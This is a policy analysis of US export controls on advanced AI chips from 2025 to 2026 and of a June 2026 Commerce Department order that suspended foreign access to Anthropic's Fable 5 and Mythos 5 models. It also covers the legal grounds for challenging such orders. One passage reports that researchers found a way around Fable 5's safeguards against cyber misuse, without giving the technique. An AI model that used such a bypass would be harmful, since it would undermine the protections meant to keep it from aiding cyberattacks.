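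In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) eased the terms for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China by amending a paragraph from the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had disowned. The worldwide licence requirement was still in the regulations, but BIS was enforcing it only for embargoed countries and companies based there, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

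BIS could have resumed enforcement in the middle-tier countries without amending the regulations. Lenders and investors there had to decide how much to rely on its announcement without knowing the terms of the replacement rule that was supposed to follow.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took eighteen months to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. On 19 November 2026 it formally rescinded the rule in the same document that required licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Poland and Portugal needed no licence under the new text, and BIS had dropped the numerical limits for every country.

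## How stable are the chip controls that came after it?

Between May 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, and early December 2026, the US government changed its controls on advanced chips about once every two months. Six of the changes gave foreign buyers more access and five gave them less. Every change came from the executive branch, usually with little notice. China stayed in the most restricted group throughout, but the chips it could buy and the price of permission kept changing. The Gulf states bargained for large purchases. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil went from needing no licence in practice to needing one.

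### Eleven changes in nineteen months

When BIS abandoned the three tiers, it promised a "bold, inclusive strategy", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The risk-data firm Kharon pointed out that the guidance BIS issued at the same time dealt mainly with China's access to chips. Separate measures followed over the next eighteen months.

| Date | Change | Who it affected | Access |
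|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule | Its middle tier | Looser |
| May 2025 | BIS issued guidance on diversion and on using Chinese AI chips | Chinese firms and their suppliers | Tighter |
| July–August 2025 | The administration agreed to license Nvidia's H20 chip for China | China | Looser |
| September 2025 | BIS extended its blacklists to firms at least half owned by listed firms | Affiliates, many of them Chinese | Tighter |
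| November 2025 | BIS suspended that extension for a year | The same affiliates | Looser |
| November 2025 | The Commerce Department approved large sales to G42 and Humain | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Looser |
| January 2026 | BIS began to consider H200 sales case by case | China, Macau | Looser |
| April 2026 | BIS postponed a deadline in its rules for chip factories | Chip designers | Looser |
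| May 2026 | BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms need licences | Chinese-owned buyers abroad | Tighter in practice |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS required licences for five more countries and controlled rented computing | The five countries, and data centres serving Chinese firms | Tighter |
| Late November 2026 | BIS put Megaspeed and six related firms on its Entity List | Those firms | Tighter |

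The total depends on what counts as a change. Here, a rule with several parts is one change, and official guidance counts but ordinary licence decisions do not. Counting only amended regulations would give five or six.

Press reports in March 2026 described a draft rule that would have required American permission for chip exports to almost any country, with tougher conditions for larger orders. The Commerce Department withdrew it the same month. The draft would have brought back the worldwide licence requirement that BIS had disowned in 2025 under the same administration.

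### Separate deals for the Gulf

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had needed licences for advanced chips since October 2023, so their access still depended on negotiation after the United States abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 President Trump and the UAE's president announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE also promised to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. According to press reports, the two governments were discussing letting the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

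The announcement did not license any sale. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for G42 of the UAE and the same number for Humain of Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting conditions. Each company's allowance comes to at least 1.26 billion TPP (35,000 × 36,000), assuming a GB300 is at least as fast as Nvidia's earlier B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allotted an ordinary country 790 million TPP over three years, although a company with a national authorisation could have bought more than G42 was allowed.

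A deal like this may last because both sides have something to lose. The UAE's investments in the United States depend on goodwill from both governments. But other countries cannot read the terms and work out how to qualify, and the chips are still exported under individual licences, which BIS can suspend or revoke without notice. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule kept the licence requirement for the Gulf states by restoring it for Country Groups D:1 and D:4. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are both in D:4.

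### What China could buy

Before May 2025 the controls on China were tightening. Cleary Trade Watch (2025) described a series of rules, beginning in December 2024, on chips, chipmaking equipment and foreign products made with American technology. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to stay within American limits. BIS did this in an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without public rulemaking.

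The administration reversed itself in July and said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20, so the American reversal did little to increase sales.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The rule that followed on 15 January 2026 applies case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is within both limits, at about 15,800 TPP and 4,800 gigabytes per second. It has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, which BIS had blocked nine months earlier. The B200 is not within the limits, so applications to sell it to China still face a presumption of denial.

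Case-by-case review comes with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security capped a supplier's shipments of a chip to China at half the volume it ships to American customers. Exporters must also have the chips tested in the United States before shipping them to China. This testing requirement made it possible to collect the fee. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 Export Control Reform Act forbids charging for licence applications, but the government can tax the chips when they arrive from factories in Taiwan. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a parallel increase in tariffs, at a rate of 25%, on semiconductors with the same performance limits.

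A Chinese buyer's access therefore depends on both a BIS review policy and a presidential tariff, and the administration can change either one without changing the other.

### Subsidiaries and affiliates

Restrictions on Chinese-owned firms abroad also changed within weeks. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its blacklists to any firm at least 50% owned by listed firms, and the rule applied for about six weeks. After Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended it until 9 November 2026, unless BIS extended the pause. Exporters had to decide whether to keep checking who owned their customers, since the rule might return in a year.

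On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that its older licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers abroad still applied. Quartz (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Chinese AI companies had been able to get high-end chips in countries like Malaysia.

The legal requirement had not changed, and a careful exporter would have applied for licences throughout. But for a year, others could cite a published promise not to enforce the regulation containing that requirement.

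### Licences for five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the November 2026 chip rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers public comments. BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip prior notice (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the rule and directed its release.

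The licence requirement for the five countries also covers chip transfers within those countries. Combined with the older controls, it creates four levels of access.

| Where the chip is going | Does the supplier need a licence? |
|---|---|
| China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries | Yes. Officials consider chips up to the H200's class case by case for China and Macau |
| Saudi Arabia, the UAE and others in Country Groups D:1 and D:4 | Yes |
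| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the buyer's ultimate parent is American |
| Most other countries, including Germany and Poland | No, unless the buyer's ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country |

The rule thus restored a tiered system, but without numerical limits and with far fewer countries in the middle tier. It also dropped the AI Diffusion Rule's practice of applying middle-tier limits to companies as well as places. A Malaysian-owned operator now needs a licence for a data centre in Johor but not for one in Frankfurt, while an American operator needs a licence in Abu Dhabi but not in Johor.

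Listing a country also affects its chip designers. Factories that make certain advanced chips must presume the chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. They have fewer ways to do this when the designer is in a country that faces the licence requirement, so a Singaporean company may find it harder to have its own chip made in Taiwan. In April the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had postponed a deadline in the same set of rules.

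The Commerce Secretary's power to add countries to the list has few limits. The standard is a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Secretary must consult a colleague but does not need their agreement. BIS also threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. A government outside the five therefore cannot assume it will stay off the list.

### The threshold for rented computing

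The rule's other main control applies to data centres everywhere. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over the internet was not subject to its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore rent one abroad. Wiley concludes that the new rule narrows BIS's earlier position without fully overturning it, because the licence requirement applies to the chips, not the service.

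A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot avoid the control by not asking.

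An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. A data centre can therefore offer Chinese customers 757 H100s without crossing the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. For the B200, the limit is 333 chips. Because the threshold is fixed in computing power, it will allow fewer chips with each new generation unless BIS raises it, as officials repeatedly had to do with the computer limits of the 1990s.

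The new threshold is a small amount of computing power for a leading developer. A cluster at the threshold, running at its peak speed of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, would need about four years to complete the 10²⁶ operations at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. That rule's small-order exception allowed one buyer more than twice the threshold's computing power each year without a licence. The new threshold makes more sense as a limit on running models for customers, which takes fewer chips at once. BIS gave both training and running advanced models as reasons for the control.

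A company that operates in several places has to count its "linked data centres" together, meaning those that share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A German-owned operator that rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Frankfurt and another 400 in Berlin would cross the threshold only if the two sites were linked, because the total would then be 800. A Chinese company could in principle rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. Training one large model across them would be slow, but answering users' questions would work well, since each site could handle its own share. Morrison Foerster advised industry to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds sites together.

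Other provisions close familiar gaps:

- A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after receiving its chips needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export.
- Foreign-made equipment containing a covered American chip is subject to the control however small the American share. Export rules normally exempt products with little American content.
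- Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of shops and social networks, are exempt because BIS does not see the same security threat in them.

The rule also makes claims about data centres that served Chinese customers before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls some of these claims contestable. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have a reason to contest the claims.

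### Why these five?

BIS gave the same reason for all five countries, an unacceptable risk that buyers would divert chips. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) criticised the rule for offering no country-by-country evidence and for not showing how much new licences could achieve beyond better enforcement of existing rules.

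Public reporting supplies some of the missing evidence. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with subsidiaries in the region, is under investigation. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reported an allegation that it had funnelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, but Megaspeed denies this. Indonesian officials who raided its subsidiary there found server racks without the chips they should have held. Malaysia and Thailand had been under suspicion for longer. Press reports in July 2025 described a draft rule requiring licences for chip exports to both countries, but the administration did not issue it at the time.

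Brazil is harder to explain. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says the most likely reason is a data centre that TikTok, founded by China's ByteDance, plans at Pecém, a port in the north-east. If so, a country listing would cover a project that the data-centre control might not, since TikTok's video recommendations could fall under the exemption for recommender systems. A Brazilian-owned operator would still need a licence to import the chips.

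The rule's timing suggests that politics played a part, as well as evidence. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported beforehand that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, said that billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips had reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the department delayed its replacement rule.

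A licence requirement gives BIS a safeguard it lacked, because the applicant must name the buyer and the intended use before shipment, and a false statement is an offence. But a front company willing to deceive Nvidia may also be willing to deceive BIS, which would then have to check the claims on site. The exclusion for American-owned operators leaves another gap, since a Chinese customer could rent compute from them and stay below the data-centre threshold.

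### The reaction in the five countries

Malaysia's prime minister accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on other investors, according to The Straits Times. Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia responded more cautiously. Singapore's digital and trade ministries said they were discussing the rule's scope with Washington, including "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). If the talks succeeded, some local firms might get treatment closer to that of American ones. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce told CNBC that her country was prepared and did not want to be a hub for moving American goods to China. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking its industry about the effect on investment.

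Malaysia has the most at stake because it has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, AsiaOne reported. It had required permits for exporting American AI chips since July 2025. On 12 November, four days before BIS released the new rule, its trade minister said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). After the release, the ministry planned to notify all approved data-centre projects once Washington formally communicated the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)).

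These steps may help Malaysia's case, but it is unclear what would be enough. Bureaucracy Times pointed out that the rule leaves open how officials will measure success in enforcement. Listed governments therefore have no target to meet.

The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported that companies in Malaysia had called for guidance and support in getting licences. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data-centre company Digital Realty, stressed that "it's still an interim rule". Her company can wait more easily than its local competitors because it is headquartered in the US and so doesn't need the new country licences.

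### Has the trend been steady tightening?

Morrison Foerster describes a long-term trend of BIS expanding its controls since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". This claim is hard to refute because it allows for reversals, so it helps to test it separately for countries, routes around the controls and the chips that China may buy.

The enforced licence requirement has come to cover more countries. It began with China in 2022, spread to Country Groups D:1 and D:4 in 2023, and took in five more countries in 2026. BIS has not since exempted any of them. The AI Diffusion Rule appears to break this pattern only because it extended the requirement to the rest of the world but was not enforced.

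BIS has also closed more of the routes around the controls, extending them to Chinese-owned buyers abroad in 2023 and to rented computing in 2026. The exception is the affiliates rule, which it suspended.

The claim fails for the chips that China may buy. In October 2023 BIS applied a presumption of denial to data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Since January 2026, it has considered chips with a TPP of up to 21,000 case by case. The administration has made direct sales to China easier and indirect access harder, perhaps because it can tax and count direct sales. If this pattern continues, a Malaysian operator with Chinese tenants should have more trouble than a Chinese company applying to buy an H200.

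On the four measures of durability, the results also differ:

- **Legal survival:** No court ended any of the measures in the table. BIS suspended one rule after six weeks and formally removed another that it had never enforced. The 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned buyers has lasted three years.
- **Membership:** Five countries entered the enforced licence requirement in November 2026 and none left. China's place did not change.
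- **Terms:** This was the least stable part. China went from a block on the H20 to permission for the H200 in nine months, under two different payment schemes.
- **Notice:** The longest warning was for a loosening, the 38 days between Trump's H200 announcement and the rule. The five countries had three days.

BIS can still revise the November rule after comments close on 19 January 2027. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence, so they will probably have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the threshold.

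## What happened when the United States cut off foreign access to frontier models?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it shut both models down for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later. Fable 5 then returned worldwide, but Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to approved American organisations. The EU's cybersecurity agency did not get it until September. The US government has not published a list of countries whose residents may use the strongest models. Access abroad depends on the companies' rules and their private discussions with the government.

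### The lists that companies draw

Companies restricted access to hosted models by country before any government did. OpenAI publishes a list of countries and territories where customers may use its API, the interface through which other software calls its models. Any place not on the list is excluded, and OpenAI may suspend accounts used there. Excluding unlisted places by default resembles the EU's adequacy list more than American export law, although OpenAI's list is much longer and includes Algeria and Afghanistan.

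Companies enforce these lists through indirect signs of location. OpenAI blocks customers who pay with a method from an unsupported country, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, and a laptop that has connected from such a country may keep producing errors after its owner returns home. In 2025 Anthropic required Claude Pro subscribers to be physically in a supported location and to log in with a phone number from one. Neither company's checks established citizenship, so a Chinese citizen living in Paris could subscribe to Claude.

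A customer's location also reveals little about who controls it. Anthropic already excluded companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), but some were gaining access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever the company operated. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives two main reasons: Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and such companies could use Claude's outputs to train competing models. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the step as a first for an American AI company.

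Under Anthropic's rule, a Singaporean company 60% owned by a Beijing firm lost access. One with a 40% Chinese stake could keep it unless its ownership gave the Chinese side control in some other way. Officials suspended the similar BIS test for the trade truce with China, but Anthropic's rule did not depend on diplomacy. However, a company can change its list by editing its terms of service, without consulting the countries or customers affected.

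### Project Glasswing goes abroad

Anthropic granted access to its strongest cybersecurity models by organisation rather than by country. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and withheld it from the public. The programme, Project Glasswing, let defenders search their own code before attackers had comparable tools. By early June its members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

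On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic chose them mainly by how much damage an attack on their software could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Geography still mattered when Anthropic expanded access to Claude Mythos. The Financial Times named 14 of the countries included, as quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Twelve, including Japan, Germany and Australia, had been in the favoured group of the AI Diffusion Rule. The other two, Switzerland and India, had been in its middle group. Anthropic consulted the US government beforehand and said it intended to expand much further abroad.

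### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public. When a user asked it about a sensitive subject such as cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, which Anthropic expected to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards and went to a small group of Glasswing partners. Anthropic planned a standard way for vetted users to apply for Mythos 5 but had no timeline, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

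On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to create a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release (Fortune, 2026). Agencies were still working on it when Fable 5 came out a week later.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department directing it to suspend access to Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

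The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Phone numbers and payment cards do not establish citizenship, and many people use Claude through other companies' products, where Anthropic may not know who they are. Anthropic therefore cut off its American customers too, although the order did not require this. Its other models stayed available. The order was the first export control aimed at specific AI models, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026).

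Two weeks of talks followed. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). On Friday 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, to those organisations' foreign employees and to its own foreign employees (terms quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The annex listed more than 100 companies and institutions, including many of the largest American firms, according to a source in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The letter did not release Fable 5.

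On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. The table gives the position of customers at each stage.

| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | General public in supported countries | Small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Listed American organisations, as Anthropic restored their access |
| From 1 July | General public in supported countries | Approved American organisations |
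| From September | General public in supported countries | Also the EU's cybersecurity agency |

### Allies and adversaries in one tier

The June order put every country outside the United States in a single tier. A user in Ottawa had the same rights as one in Moscow, although the Canadian government had gained access to Mythos earlier that month, according to *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026). The order also covered a Canadian engineer working in Seattle. The ordinary deemed-export rule exempts permanent US residents, but Anthropic described no such exemption in the letter. BIS did not move any country between its lettered groups, so Canada's place in the export regulations did not change.

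The order was broader than the threat that worried officials. Reuters reported that they feared misuse by military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. Barring only those countries would have depended on the same location checks that Chinese companies had already evaded through foreign subsidiaries, and a Russian intelligence officer with a German account would have looked like any other German customer.

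This argument is much weaker for Project Glasswing, because Anthropic knew who its partners were and required them to meet security conditions before they got access. The government could have exempted the vetted partners in allied countries on the first day, without asking Anthropic to verify anyone new.

The annex of 26 June solved the verification problem by replacing the nationality test with a list of organisations the government trusted, so Anthropic had to identify only the account holder. A French citizen working for a listed American bank could now use Mythos 5, but a French power company could not, even if it had joined Project Glasswing, because the first list contained only American organisations.

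A named list is harder than a tier for a country trying to secure access. Poland could ask to join the favoured group of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have benefited all its companies. With a named list, each organisation needs its own approval, but officials can add or remove one without affecting the others.

Hosted access also ended and returned faster than access to chips could have. Fable 5's users lost the model on a Friday evening and got it back 19 days later. Earlier changes to country lists gave customers more notice, except those that took effect on publication.

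The order hurt the United States too, because American accounts were also shut down. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider controls that check users' nationality. If companies build them, a future order could cut off foreigners and leave Americans connected. Foreign users would then lose their most effective protection, which is that cutting them off also cuts off American customers.

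Reddie, who directs a research group on risk and security at the University of California, Berkeley, attributes the difficulty to what export law was designed to control. The weights of Fable 5 never left the United States, and BIS was not enforcing the one control it had written for weights. People abroad only used the model remotely, and lawyers still disagree about whether that is an export.

### Europe's invitation

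ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was about to join Project Glasswing when the order arrived. Anthropic had invited it after meeting European Commission officials in San Francisco on 29 May. The EU first had to set up a secure way to use Anthropic's Mythos model, and ENISA did not yet have access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that both sides were still discussing the terms in early June.

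On 18 June the EU's cybersecurity agency met Anthropic in San Francisco. The two had arranged the meeting before the order, according to *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic on Thursday, EU Commission says* (Landauro, 2026). The talks had reportedly shifted towards how Anthropic could keep its offer without breaching US government instructions. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* called the episode a lesson in dependency, since the EU had no comparable model of its own to test.

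ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026), published on the 10th. That was 104 days after the San Francisco meeting in May. The order was in force for only 18 of those days, and 72 came after the Commerce Department had lifted it, so the order cannot explain the whole delay. Europe's security arrangements and Anthropic's continuing talks with Washington about foreign partners probably took some of the time, but neither side has said how much.

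The delay matters because defenders want to find flaws before attackers do. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that such models will transform defenders' work only if access to them is reliable and uninterrupted.

### OpenAI's turn

The same month, the White House limited another company's model without using export law. Its cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

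OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would decide on each customer separately until the wider release, according to The Decoder, citing The Information. On 26 June OpenAI opened the preview to about 20 organisations, which it did not name. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and temporary, and said it did not want government-controlled access to become the norm. Altman hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

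OpenAI's limits applied to nearly all Americans as well as foreigners, so government approval mattered more than a customer's country. The limits also caused less disruption than Anthropic's shutdown because nobody had yet built anything on GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's treatment makes it less likely that the June order was meant to punish Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over limits on the military use of its models. OpenAI had no such dispute, yet it faced restrictions within two weeks, although these came as a request before release rather than a binding order after it.

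### Speed against process

Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass defended the outcome as two weeks of diligent work that protected American security and the country's lead in AI. A stronger argument for acting quickly is that the model was hosted, so anyone with an account could have tried the technique Amazon's researchers had found. Writing a public rule would have taken months and might have drawn attention to the weakness. A letter took effect the same day, and the department could withdraw it just as quickly.

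The letter also led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and to promise the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted officials to do so under a statute, through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Instead, it had received a letter that gave no specific reasons and, at first, only verbal evidence. It objected that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps, so a government that recalled models for a single such gap could stop almost any release.

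Anthropic's main factual claim was that the order removed little risk, because several weaker models already on sale could do what the Amazon report described. If so, the government withdrew a product used by hundreds of millions of people while the same capability remained available elsewhere. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this conclusion, having filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier. It also reported that the Commerce Department's own testing centre considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. That supports its claim about the safeguards, but not necessarily its claim about the order, since the officials who issued the order may have known of threats they did not disclose.

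Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for such weaknesses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a technique by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. It could help officials decide when to act but not whose access to cut, and a severe weakness could still lead to another order against every foreign user.

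### Who can use the strongest models abroad now

The general-purpose models are available again in the countries that Anthropic supports. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and the Commerce Department imposed no new ban on foreign users after either release. After 30 June, export controls no longer barred foreign partners from Mythos 5, but Anthropic still limited the model to approved American organisations while it coordinated wider access with the government.

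Some foreign partners have since regained a place in Project Glasswing. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* lists ENISA and NATO among the project's roughly 200 organisations. It is unclear how many of the foreign companies that joined in June now have Mythos 5. ENISA received Mythos 5 but not its successor, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released to approved partners just over a week earlier.

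Britain's pre-release access to Anthropic's models narrowed in September. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before release, although comparable American organisations had access, the Financial Times reported. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes British officials' fears that American AI companies were turning protectionist to match the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, called it "just the start of what is to come".

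OpenAI's conduct that month suggests that Washington had not imposed a general ban on early foreign testing. The British institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and ENISA received both Astra and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security work. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI still limited Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5.1 more likely reflects its own decision or an understanding with the government that neither has made public.

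Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, has a more regular application process. Organisations can apply through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and large business customers can reach the model through Anthropic's security product, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). These routes depend on what an organisation wants to do with the model, and TrustList mentions no nationality test. It is not known how many foreign applicants have succeeded.

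As of early December 2026, the United States had no published rule on which countries' residents may use which hosted models, and no list of allies exempt from a future order. The June executive order created only a voluntary framework, and the November 2026 chip rule dealt with hardware and removed the old classification for weights. Yet when Fable 5 returned, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No published regulation requires that approval or explains how a company gets it. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* identifies the lack of a set process as the episode's most important lesson.

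The European Commission and ENISA are preparing their own plan for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The platform could satisfy an American developer's security conditions and shorten the next negotiation. The Commerce Department could still end access with another letter.

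## Can an access tier be challenged in court?

An American company can sue over an export restriction that cuts it off from chips or models, but it has few legal grounds and little time. Congress exempted export controls from the court review that applies to most federal agencies, and no American court has struck down any of the export lists described so far. A lawsuit over the June 2026 directive ended without a ruling because the Commerce Department restored access a week after the plaintiff sued. Other governments can complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), but the United States can stall a ruling there indefinitely.

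### What export law leaves out

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, most federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments on it. People harmed by the final rule can ask a federal court to set it aside. The judges check whether the agency obeyed the law and whether its decision was "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that its own evidence contradicts. The agency has to give the court the file on which it based the decision.

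The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's actions under the Act from the APA's sections on rulemaking and judicial review (U.S. Code, *§ 4821. Administrative procedure*). Two exceptions cover penalties, so a company that BIS wants to fine gets a hearing. In theory a company could defy an order and then fight the penalty, but few would take that risk to get before a judge. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic threatened criminal as well as civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

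The two remaining kinds of claim are that a restriction violates the Constitution, for example by suppressing speech or taking away a protected interest without notice, and that the agency acted *ultra vires*, beyond the powers Congress gave it. Foreign companies with no presence in the United States generally cannot claim constitutional rights, so a Malaysian data-centre operator would usually have only the *ultra vires* claim.

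### Changji Esquel's "Hail Mary pass"

Changji Esquel, a Chinese company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang, made that claim in court. In July 2020 the Commerce Department put it and ten other Chinese companies on the Entity List for their alleged part in forced labour and other abuses of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. The company denied the allegation, sued in 2021, and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended its listing during the case. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, refused in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022).

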